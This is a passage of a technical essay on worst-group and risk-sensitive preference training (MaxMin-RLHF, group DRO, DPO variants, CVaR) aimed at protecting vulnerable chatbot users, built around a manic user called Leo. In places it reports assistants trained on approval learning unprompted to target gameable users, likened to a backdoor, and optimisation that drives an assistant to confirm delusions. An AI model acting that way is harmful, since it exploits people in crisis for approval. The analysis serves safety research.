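*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-group objective to RLHF. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains a separate preference model for each group. It then repeatedly finds the group whose preference model gives the assistant's replies the lowest average score, and trains the assistant to raise that score. Sagawa and colleagues had moved away from an earlier algorithm that also picked a single worst group at each step, because it was sometimes unstable.

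In a small experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. In a larger experiment with Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, GPT-4 played raters with opposing tastes. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's replies beat those of the original model:

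| Tastes of the two groups | Ordinary RLHF, equal groups | Ordinary RLHF, groups of 10 to 1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert-level answers | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| Concise or detailed answers | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

When the majority group was ten times the size of the minority, ordinary RLHF made the assistant worse than the original for the minority in all three cases. In the first pair, the single preference model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting raters from equally large groups, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary RLHF on equal groups. In that comparison, MaxMin-RLHF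 raised the worst-served group's win rate by only 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points. The test used 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about seven points, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

Preference scores have no common zero, so an arbitrary shift in one group's scores could change which group counts as worst off. A developer would first need to choose a common zero, for example by setting the original model's average score to zero for every group. Even then, one point might mean more to one group than to another.

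Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate preference models by building on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on people's comparisons directly. For a chosen reply *y*₊ and a rejected reply *y*₋, the DPO loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

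where σ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The loss falls as the assistant becomes more likely to write the chosen reply, and less likely to write the rejected one, than the starting model was. Group Robust Preference Optimization minimizes the largest group's average of this loss, "largest" meaning the highest average rather than the most members. Its updates resemble those of Sagawa and colleagues, with a correction so that small groups do not lose influence by appearing less often. Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate the method to GRPO, but that abbreviation more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated training algorithm.

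The method also writes each person's group into the prompt, so the assistant can answer the groups differently. Ramesh and colleagues use the fact that, in this setting, the assistant with the best average penalized reward is also the best possible for the worst group, provided it can adjust its reply to every prompt freely. This corresponds to the perfect detector in the example, which protects vulnerable users without lowering the average gain. Real models share parameters across prompts, so they can't adjust each reply freely, and the group weights can still make a difference. On data about the opinions of groups around the world, they report that their method significantly improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups.

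A later test was less encouraging. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, propose a "tri-level" method that prepares an assistant for three kinds of change between training and use:

- The proportions of the groups may change, so the method raises the weights of groups with high loss, within a set distance of their training proportions.
- People may word their prompts differently, so the method alters the numbers that represent each prompt in whatever direction most increases the loss.
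- Some recorded preferences may be wrong, so the method assumes that a small fraction of them could be reversed.

Each round of training finds the worst alterations to the prompts, updates the group weights and then updates the assistant. Jian and Yang tested this on the Emotion dataset, using two artificial scoring functions to decide which replies counted as preferred. An algorithm divided the examples into six groups of similar text. When the proportions of the groups changed, a small Qwen model trained with DPO ranked 76.15% of pairs correctly in its worst group. Group weighting alone, which includes Group Robust Preference Optimization as a special case, raised this accuracy only to 76.76%, and on a small Llama model it made almost no difference (83.44% before and 83.39% after). The full method reached 81.65% on the Qwen model. Most of that gain probably came from altering the prompts,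 which reached 80.43% by itself.

The groups in these experiments consisted of photographs, sentences, tastes in style, opinions or clusters of similar text, and none was defined by vulnerability. Rakhmasari and colleagues applied Group Robust Preference Optimization to questions about European financial regulation, and did not define groups by vulnerability either. The results show that worst-group training can help a minority that ordinary training neglects, but they provide no direct evidence about people in crisis.

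### Approval is the wrong loss

Like the method by Brodkey and colleagues, these preference methods follow a group's choices even when those choices harm its members. Suppose people with delusions prefer a reply that confirms the delusion to a cautious one in 90% of comparisons, while other people prefer the confirming reply in 30%. If the assistant's scores imply 30% for everyone, the average loss is 1.12 for people with delusions and 0.61 for other users. Worst-group training therefore increases the weight on people with delusions. If the assistant can recognise them, it learns to match their 90% preference and their loss falls to 0.33. The lower loss counts as an improvement for the worst-off group, even though the assistant now confirms more delusions.

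DPO turns this prediction directly into behaviour. Fitting a 90% preference multiplies the odds of the confirming reply over the cautious one by 9 to the power of 1/β, which is 9 if β is 1 and about 3.5 billion if β is 0.1. Training would normally stop well before reaching a factor that large, but it would push the odds in that direction.

If the assistant could not recognise people with delusions, worst-group training would make it more inclined to confirm strange beliefs for all users, because a small group prefers those replies. The largest group loss is lowest when the scores imply a 50% preference for the confirming reply among all users. Ordinary training would settle at about 31% if people with delusions made up 2% of the data.

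MaxMin-RLHF has the same problem, because it learns each group's score from that group's choices. An assistant that can distinguish groups can protect vulnerable users with little loss to others when the objective measures wellbeing, but it can also harm them more precisely when the objective measures approval. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the assistant learned to target gameable users without being told to. Worst-group training on approval could further encourage this.

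These methods can still protect people who judge their own interests well but whom the majority outvotes, such as the students who need to hear about Pell Grants and people in crisis who prefer honest help. However, a developer cannot assume that a vulnerable group judges its own interests well, and the group's judgment may be better for some kinds of replies than for others. Someone with a delusion may be able to tell very well whether a reply is condescending but not whether it is true.

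Protecting vulnerable users therefore requires a measure of harm. The algorithm can stay the same if *L*_g becomes the average harm that the assistant's replies do to group *g*, as judged by clinicians or estimated from how people fare later. In the earlier example, the confirming reply is worth −4 to the small group and the cautious one +0.2, so the extra weight would now push the assistant towards caution. A developer should apply this measure to every group, because using approval for most people and harm for the rest would again mean comparing scores on unrelated scales.

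A measure of harm can also be wrong. Rakhmasari and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave their highest score to a version of the assistant that cited the law copiously, although most of its extra citations were unsupported. A judge of crisis conversations might similarly reward a reply for listing helplines, even if it didn't answer the person. Paternalism is also a reasonable worry, because a developer who overrides a group's preferences may mistake an unusual religion for a delusion. Developers can address this by limiting the measure to severe harms on which clinicians largely agree, rather than returning to approval.

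### Memorizing a small group

Even the right measure may fail if a group is so small that the model can memorize its training examples. Sagawa and colleagues first trained their models with standard settings until the models fitted nearly all the training data. Worst-group accuracy on the hair-colour task was then 100% in training but 41.1% on new photographs, the same as with ordinary training. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, giving one group more weight makes almost no difference to the model.

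Two remedies stop the model from fitting the training data perfectly. A strong penalty on large parameter values raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on new photographs to 86.7%, and stopping training early raised it to 88.3%. With ordinary training, the same changes lowered worst-group accuracy further, because a model that could no longer fit all the training data lost accuracy on the rare cases first. On the sentence task, which used a language model, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

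A further remedy allows for the fact that small groups usually do worse on new data than in training. It adds a term to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here *n*_g is the number of examples from group *g*, and the developer chooses *C*. On the bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When *C* was too large, the model did better on small groups but worse on large ones.

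Crisis groups could be smaller than any of these. In a set of 33,000 comparisons, a group that made up 0.07% of the data would have about 23. With *C* set to 1, the formula would add 0.21 to that group's loss and less than 0.01 to everyone else's. But Sagawa and colleagues used separate examples from each group to decide when to stop training and how large *C* should be, and a group with 23 comparisons has few to set aside for this. Jian and Yang's guarantee for their method also depends on the smallest group. The bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of that group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group.

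### Groups with noisy ratings

A group can have a high loss because its ratings are inconsistent, not because the assistant serves it badly. If its members choose between replies at random, no model can get its average loss below 0.69. If another group prefers one reply 90% of the time and the model predicts 75%, that group's loss is 0.40 and could fall to 0.33. Group DRO still shifts weight to the random group, where there is nothing to learn, and stops improving the other. Frightened or exhausted people may well rate erratically, so this could easily happen with crisis data.

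Jian and Yang's allowance for wrong preferences partly addresses this. If a fraction ρ of a group's recorded choices might be reversed, and ρ is below one half, the best lead for the preferred reply, measured by the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula, is

$$\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Ordinary DPO keeps pushing to widen the preferred response's lead, even for a comparison that appears only once in the data, whereas setting ρ to 5% stops the lead at 2.9, equivalent to 95% confidence. In tests where Jian and Yang deliberately reversed some preferences, their method beat its rivals when many of the clearest choices were reversed, but a method designed for random errors did better on those. This allowance for noise reduces overconfidence, but the developer still can't tell from it whether a group's high loss comes from noisy data or from neglect of the group in training.

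Measuring regret addresses that question more directly. Regret is the gap between a result and the best result that was possible. Applied to groups, the objective would become

$$\min_\theta\max_g\big[L_g(\theta)-L_g^*\big]$$

where *L*_g* is the lowest loss that any version of the assistant could achieve for group *g*. The random group would have a regret of zero and the other group 0.07, so training would concentrate on the group it could help. Estimating *L*_g* for a small group is difficult, though, since a separate model trained on 23 comparisons would mostly learn their noise.

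Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested training for low regret as protection against a different danger, errors in the preference model. On a separate, more trusted preference model, training for the worst case reached a peak score of 0.79, a standard RLHF algorithm with no such protection reached 1.20, and training for the lowest worst-case regret reached 1.43. The experiment involved no user groups, but it shows that too much pessimism can leave an assistant worse than one trained with no protection.

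### Levelling down

Levelling down means making better-off people worse off without helping anyone. Strict worst-group training doesn't reward levelling down, but it doesn't prevent it either. In the earlier example, giving the two groups +0.7 and +0.2 scores the same as giving them both +0.2. Strict worst-group training can also impose a large loss on one group for a tiny gain to the other. It ranks Y above the detector that flags 99% of the small group, even though Y gives each member of the large group 0.21 points less and each member of the small group only about 0.04 more.

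Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they also explore a compromise between the worst group and the average. Jian and Yang offer another compromise by limiting how far the group weights can move from the groups' real shares. If the limit is 20 percentage points, the small group's weight can rise from 2% to 22%. The 99% detector then scores 0.74, ahead of the 90% detector at 0.72, Y at 0.59 and X at −0.10. Even a five-point limit would make Y preferable to X, so a developer can rule out the most harmful assistant without ignoring everyone else.

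Minimizing the largest regret leads to the same choice without a limit on the weights. A group's regret is its shortfall from its best possible result, which is +1 for the large group and +0.2 for the small one. The largest regret for either group is 4.2 with X, 0.42 with the 90% detector, 0.3 with Y and 0.09 with the 99% detector. Regret includes the large group's loss under Y, which does not affect the strict objective as long as the small group remains worse off.

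## Training when vulnerability is unlabelled and temporary

Group DRO and the method by Brodkey and colleagues work only if the developer has labels showing who belongs to which group. Developers seldom have such labels for vulnerability. Users seldom tell the developer that they are in crisis, and someone who is becoming manic may feel better than ever and not recognise that they are vulnerable. Vulnerability can also change over time, so an accurate label may be wrong within a couple of months.

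Suppose Leo has used an assistant for a year. Like most users, he gives a thumbs-up to about 80% of the replies he rates. Then, over two weeks, he becomes manic. In the first week he sleeps less and asks about a business idea. By the end of the second week he is chatting until four in the morning, planning to remortgage his house and giving every reply a thumbs-up. To protect people like him, training would have to give more weight to his conversations from those two weeks, even though nobody has told the developer that he is ill.

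### Preparing for every nearby mix of users

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume that the data contain latent groups, whose members nobody has labelled. The developer needs to know only a lower limit, α_min, on the size of the smallest group. Training then minimizes the worst average loss over every reweighting *Q* of the data *P* that stays within a set distance:

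$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)],\qquad r=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\right)^2$$

The distance *D* is the average of (*w* − 1)², where *w* is the factor by which *Q* changes an example's weight. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that no group's average loss can exceed this worst case, so lowering it protects every group without having to identify any. The worst reweighting gives no weight to examples with a loss below a threshold, and above the threshold the weight grows with the loss.

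They also model what happens when badly served users leave. Suppose an app gains 1,000 new users a month from each of two groups. If 90% of one group stay each month, its numbers level off at 10,000. If only 60% of the other group stay, that group levels off at 2,500 and supplies a fifth of the data instead of half. Ordinary training then serves the smaller group worse, so more of its members leave. In one simulation, two groups began equally large and equally well served, but after 500 rounds of ordinary training one had almost disappeared from the data. The robust method remained stable, with about 80% accuracy.

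An experiment with human users tested a keyboard that suggests the next word and was trained on tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets in one dialect or the other, then reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the keyboard. The researchers used 1,000 sets of these answers to simulate how the user base would change. The robust method raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the Standard American English group.

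This method would not find Leo. If a preference model gives every reply an 80% chance of a thumbs-up, its average loss is 0.50 on ordinary users' ratings but only 0.22 on each of Leo's, because he always gives the thumbs-up it predicted. If it learns that people who write as he does nearly always approve, its loss on his ratings falls almost to zero. The method gives the extra weight to thumbs-down ratings, most of which come from people who are well and annoyed about something.

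Hashimoto and colleagues also assume that people leave as their loss rises, but a manic user who enjoys the replies may stay and chat more. If a group gained 1,000 users a month and harmful replies raised its monthly retention from 90% to 95%, it would level off at 20,000 users instead of 10,000, and its approval would make up a growing share of the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noise is also a problem. For a group of 1 in 300, *r* is about 89,000, whereas a reweighting made up entirely of thumbs-down ratings is at a distance of only 4. Training against such a wide range of reweightings would push the model towards predicting a 50% chance of approval for any reply that gets mixed ratings, which would make the model useless.

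### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler method in *Just Train Twice*. The developer trains a model in the ordinary way, stops early and collects the training examples it gets wrong. A second model then trains on the same data with those examples repeated many times. The method assumes that ordinary training fails mostly on the groups that need help.

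They tried it on the bird, hair-colour and sentence tasks that Sagawa and colleagues used, and on a task of recognizing toxic online comments. The middle columns give accuracy on the worst group:

| Task | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of repeated examples from the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| Hair colour | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 9.4% |
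| Sentences | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 2.2% |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 7.8% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Most of the repeated examples came from other groups, but the worst group made up only about 1% of each dataset, so even a 2.2% share of the repeated examples was an improvement. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the whole method can fail if the first model overfits its training data, because a model that makes no mistakes leaves no examples to repeat.

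Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose settings such as when to stop training the first model. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on the birds and 40.6% on hair colour. With only 119 labelled bird photographs, however, the method reached 86.9%, and with half as many it reached 76.0%. Crises are much harder to label because they are rare. If they occur in 1 in 300 conversations, a random sample of 119 would probably contain none, and finding 100 would mean reading about 30,000 conversations.

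Leo's ratings would never be among the repeated examples, because the first model predicts a thumbs-up and he gives one. A manic user's thumbs-down on a reply that urged sleep might be among them, but repeating it would only strengthen the wrong lesson, that the assistant should not urge sleep.

### Clusters and mixtures

Clustering can find groups without ratings. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduces George, which clusters the features that a trained model computes from its inputs and treats the clusters as groups for robust training. It assumes that people who need different treatment also differ in those features. On four datasets, it improved results for the worst-performing subclass without subclass labels. Jian and Yang formed their groups similarly.

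Leo's messages from the second week might well cluster with those of other people who write at length about grand plans. His messages from the first week would probably be grouped with ordinary business questions. Training would give even the later cluster extra weight only if its loss was high, and Leo's ratings keep that loss low.

Mixture models infer types of people from their choices. Chakraborty and colleagues used an expectation-maximization algorithm, which assigns each person to the preference model that best explains all their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. With 60 simulated users from two equal groups, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. But the developer has to set the number of types, and the algorithm assigns each person exactly one.

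Suppose one type of user chooses an enthusiastic reply over a cautious one 40% of the time, and another type does so 90% of the time. While Leo was well, he made 200 choices at the 40% rate. He has chosen the enthusiastic reply all 40 times since. The algorithm would still assign him to the first type and move him only after 186 enthusiastic choices in a row. Sorting each week's choices separately would detect the change much faster. If 1 week in 300 belongs to the second type, and all ten of Leo's choices in a week are enthusiastic, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the week belongs to that type.

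But faster recognition could make things worse. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few comparisons, assuming that each type of person has a fixed one. From Leo's recent choices alone, such a model could correctly infer that he wants enthusiasm, and an assistant trained to satisfy that preference would respond with enthusiasm.

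Comparisons may also not show why people disagree. If half of all choices favour the enthusiastic reply, users may be split into two lasting groups, or everyone may be indifferent and forced to pick. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) analyses when these two cases can be distinguished from the data. If preferences change with a person's temporary state, a third possibility is that everyone prefers enthusiasm half of the time. Anonymous comparisons would look the same in all three cases. The developer could distinguish lasting groups from changing states by linking each person's choices over time, which requires keeping a history of each person.

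No refinement of these methods will pick out Leo's conversations as long as loss measures how badly the model predicts his approval. If loss were instead based on clinicians' scores of how harmful the replies are, his late-night conversations could have some of the highest losses in the data. Methods that need no vulnerability labels, including training on the worst fraction of cases (CVaR), could then give those conversations more weight.

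### How often a detector would be right

A developer could also try to recognise vulnerable users from what they write. Let *p* be the share of conversations that show severe vulnerability, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of those it flags) and *c* its specificity (the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone). The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

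If 1 in 300 conversations is severe, as in the Claude data, then 300,000 conversations include 1,000 severe ones. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 950 of these and miss 50. It would also flag 1% of the other 299,000, which is 2,990 false alarms, so only 24% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, specificity would have to rise to about 99.7%.

The result also depends on what the detector checks. This table assumes the same accuracy throughout, which is generous for single messages:

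| What the detector checks | Rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations, for severe vulnerability | 0.33% | 24% |
| ChatGPT users over a week, for signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 6% |
| ChatGPT messages, for the same signs | 0.01% | 1% |

An alarm that is right 24% of the time easily justifies a more careful reply, but it wouldn't justify calling the police or locking the account. In the earlier example of two assistants, the cautious one left an ordinary user 0.3 points worse off and a vulnerable user 4.2 points better off. On those figures, caution is worthwhile whenever the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 0.3/(0.3 + 4.2), or about 7%.

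False alarms also accumulate. A healthy person who has ten conversations a week would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm each week, and would almost certainly have one within a year. Requiring two alarms in the same week would cut the weekly chance to 0.4%. It would still catch nearly everyone with five severe conversations that week, but only about 8% of those with one severe conversation among ten. These figures treat errors as independent, but a novelist who writes about psychosis might set off the detector every day.

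A detector with an overall sensitivity of 95% could also miss the first week of Leo's episode, when a warning would be most useful. Most severe conversations probably take place once an episode is well under way, so the detector could reach 95% by catching those.

### What developers have published

OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress more reliably. It has also redirected sensitive conversations to safer models, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. This requires some way of detecting such conversations.

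OpenAI reported improvements in ChatGPT's replies, not in its detection of vulnerable users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis. That figure doesn't measure what share of people with psychosis ChatGPT recognises, or what share of healthy people it wrongly treats as ill. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that OpenAI built its tests for delusions, psychosis and mania around difficult cases, so their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

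Anthropic's study of Claude conversations comes closer to reporting a measured accuracy. Its first filter had a sensitivity of about 90%, but it screened for relevance rather than distress.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says that a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day the user is active and their pattern of use. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the prediction can change, and that adults whose accounts move into the teenage version can verify their age to leave it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers have been moved into the teenage version. The system leans towards caution when it is uncertain, and late-night use can count towards a younger estimate. We can't work out an error rate from the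 list of signals or these complaints.

Detecting age should be much easier than detecting a crisis. If 10% of users were under 18, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right in 91% of its alarms. Users can also prove their age with a document, but no comparable document proves that someone isn't manic. The behavioural signals might still help with Leo if the developer compared them with his own past behaviour. For example, the developer could detect that a user who used to log off at eleven now writes at four every morning, whatever he is writing about.

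### Using the same cues to protect and to target

A detector that identifies Leo so that the assistant can be careful with him could also help a company that sells risky investments target him. Depending on the training signal, the assistant can learn to use the same cues for either purpose. Williams and colleagues compare the targeting in their experiments to a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, except that no attacker put it there.

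The models in those experiments picked out gameable users without a separate detector. An assistant could therefore treat some users worse even if its developer decided it was safest not to infer vulnerability at all, and the developer would find this harder to notice without a detector of its own.

The case for restricting detectors is stronger. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* raises the misuse of inferred labels as an ethical problem. A stored note that someone may be psychotic could do them lasting damage if it reached an employer or a family court. Under European law, the note would probably count as health data, even if the person never mentioned their health.

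A developer could limit these risks by keeping the detector's output away from advertising and sales, and by deleting it after a short time. It could also exclude the user's approval from the reward in any flagged conversation. If the detector flagged a conversation by mistake, the developer would lose only some ordinary ratings. Writing a warning into the prompt would be less safe, because an assistant still trained on approval could learn to use the warning to target vulnerable users. Testers could check for such targeting by sending the same request with and without signs of mania and having clinicians compare the replies.

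### Person, conversation or moment

The developer also has to decide whether protection applies to a person, a conversation or a single reply. OpenAI's figures show signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages, which suggests that a check on single messages would miss most messages from affected users. If these users write as many messages as other people, about one in seven of their messages shows a sign. If they write three times as many, about one in 21 does.

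Whole conversations provide more context than single turns, but they can be too long to show which part caused the harm. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes SDPO, a method that trains on key segments of a dialogue to address both problems. In Leo's case, the segment might be the dozen exchanges in which a vague idea became a plan to remortgage the house. But his decline happened over many conversations, and a segment from one of them would not show how much he had changed.

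Only a record of the person over time would show that, but keeping one means monitoring their mental state, and it can leave them labelled long after they have recovered. Suppose an episode has the same chance of ending every week and a median length of 17 weeks, roughly what people reported to Morrin and colleagues. Of the people correctly flagged, 85% would still be unwell four weeks later, but only 12% would be after a year. A flag for mania should therefore expire within months unless new signs appear, and a flag for an acute crisis probably within days. A flag for being a minor can last until the person's eighteenth birthday.

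The reply should still depend on the request. If Leo asks for a spreadsheet formula during his episode, the assistant should give him the formula, because treating him as a patient would be insulting and useless. If he asks how quickly he can remortgage, his recent history is a good reason for the assistant to be cautious.

Unlike live protection, training can use labels collected after an episode has ended. Leo may not know in March that he is manic, but by September he may be able to say when the episode started and ended. If he and other volunteers shared those dates and their conversations, the developer would have real labels for a temporary state. A few hundred volunteers might be enough, since Just Train Twice needed only a small labelled set to choose its settings. As with donated transcripts, though, people who still believed their delusions would be missing.

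## Training against the worst conversations

A developer can train on the conversations that clinicians rate as most harmful, whoever had them, instead of looking for vulnerable people like Leo. The usual objective is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance of the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Let *R* be the reward for a whole conversation, such as a wellbeing score. The value-at-risk at level α is the value of *R* that separates the worst fraction α of conversations from the rest, and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average *R* within that fraction. If α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the reward of the worst conversation, the quantity that the maximin rule maximizes.

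Suppose a developer tests two policies (versions of the assistant's behaviour) on 1,000 conversations each:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | +1 in 999 conversations, −100 in one | +0.8 in all 1,000 |
| Mean | 0.899 | 0.8 |
| Value-at-risk at 1% | 1 | 0.8 |
| CVaR at 1% | −9.1 | 0.8 |

The worst 1% of A's conversations, the disaster and nine good ones, average −9.1. A ranks above B on the mean but below it on CVaR. A also ranks higher on value-at-risk, because that measure depends only on the tenth-worst score and would be the same if the disaster had scored −1,000.

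CVaR still dilutes the disaster, but by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. The choice of α therefore matters when the harm is milder. If A's worst conversation had scored −5, its CVaR would be 0.4 at the 1% level, which favours B, and 0.88 at the 5% level, which favours A. The scale also matters, because the two policies would tie at the 1% level if the lowest possible score were −1.

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR can be calculated without sorting the conversations. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give the version for rewards:

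$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)_+\big]\right\}$$

Here η is a trial threshold, and (η − *R*)₊ is a conversation's shortfall, meaning how far it scores below η, or zero if it doesn't. The expectation averages the shortfall over all conversations. The formula is highest when η equals the value-at-risk, which is 1 for policy A. Only the disaster scores below 1, by 101 points, so the average shortfall is 0.101 and the formula gives 1 − 0.101/0.01 = −9.1. With η = 0, it gives −10. The developer can therefore adjust η and the assistant together during training.

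### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

CVaR is also the result of the worst permitted reweighting of the data:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}[qR]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le q\le \frac{1}{\alpha},\;\;\mathbb{E}[q]=1$$

Each conversation gets a weight *q*. The weights average 1, and none can exceed 1/α. If a group supplies a share *p* of the conversations, and *p* is at least α, then its conversations can each be given a weight of 1/*p* and all others zero. The weighted average reward is then the group's own average reward, which can't be lower than CVaR because CVaR is the minimum over all permitted weightings.

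If CVaR at the 1% level is 0.8, every group that accounts for at least 1% of conversations averages at least 0.8. The group could be teenagers, people writing at four in the morning, or people with a combination of traits that nobody thought to check. Group DRO, by contrast, protects only the groups the developer has listed.

Liu and colleagues point out in their Just Train Twice paper that the guarantee is most useful when α is close to the size of the smallest group that needs protection. It weakens quickly for smaller groups. If no conversation can score above 1, a CVaR of 0.8 at the 1% level ensures an average of at least 0.4 for a group making up 1 in 300 conversations. For a group making up 0.07% of conversations, it ensures an average of only −1.9 or higher.

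A developer can also report the smallest group size at which the worst case is still acceptable, which *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes. If an average of zero is acceptable, policy A passes only for groups that supply at least 10.1% of conversations.

There is some evidence that training in this way helps groups the developer never specified. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) trained models to do well on every subpopulation of a given size, and found that the models also did well on unseen subpopulations. The tasks included predicting wine quality and reoffending.

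### Learning from the worst of a batch

The standard training method comes from Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, who used it to teach a program to play Tetris. Applied to an assistant, it would work like this:

1. The current assistant holds *N* conversations, and a grader scores each one.
2. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position α*N* from the bottom as the threshold.
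3. The developer discards every conversation that scored above the threshold.
4. Training makes the replies in the remaining conversations less likely, in proportion to how far each conversation fell below the threshold.

As a formula, the update is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat v}(R_i-\hat v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where *v̂* is the threshold and π_θ(τᵢ) is the probability of all the assistant's replies in conversation *i*. Subtracting the threshold is essential. Tamar and colleagues show that an ordinary update applied to the worst samples can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

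The main drawback is the number of conversations needed. If α is 0.001, a batch of 512 conversations contains half a tail case on average, and about 60% of batches contain none. The method rounds half a conversation up to one, so the threshold is the worst conversation's own score. That conversation's distance below the threshold is therefore zero, and the update changes nothing, even if the conversation was a disaster. To have 100 tail cases for each update, the developer would need 100,000 conversations and would discard almost all of them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) puts the general loss of efficiency at a factor of 1/α.

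Coarse grades cause a similar failure. Suppose a grader uses four levels, 2% of conversations get the lowest one for severe harm, and α is 1%. Because the lowest grade is more common than α, every conversation kept for the update scores exactly the threshold. The update is then zero again, and training would stall. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) says that researchers often overlook this problem because they assume rewards are continuous.

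Discarding good conversations also discards examples of what to do. Greenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a maze that has a short route to the goal and a longer, safe one. A guard is on the short route 20% of the time, and an agent that meets it loses an average of 32 points, twice the value of reaching the goal. If the agent learns only from its worst 5% of attempts, those are all ones in which it met the guard or never reached the goal, so it never learns from the attempts that took the safe route. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". An assistant could have the same problem if it handled a delusion well in one conversation out of ten and was trained only on the failures.

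### Gradual tightening and oversampling

Greenberg and colleagues' first remedy is to lower α gradually. Training starts with the whole batch, so the model can learn what good behaviour looks like, and then drops more and more of the better episodes until only the worst fraction α remains.

The second is to oversample risky situations. If crises make up 1 in 300 prompts, a batch of 512 has fewer than two on average. Raising their share to one in three gives about 170, and weighting each at 0.01 restores the original proportions. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would recover the efficiency lost by discarding the rest. Their sampler learns which conditions lead to bad results, but only among conditions the developer can control, as with simulated users or a stock of saved prompts. Oversampling wouldn't help much with the first week of Leo's episode, when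 his prompts looked like ordinary business questions.

With both remedies, their method learned faster than the standard one and achieved better average and worst-case results in the maze, a driving simulation and a server-allocation task. They used α levels as low as 1%.

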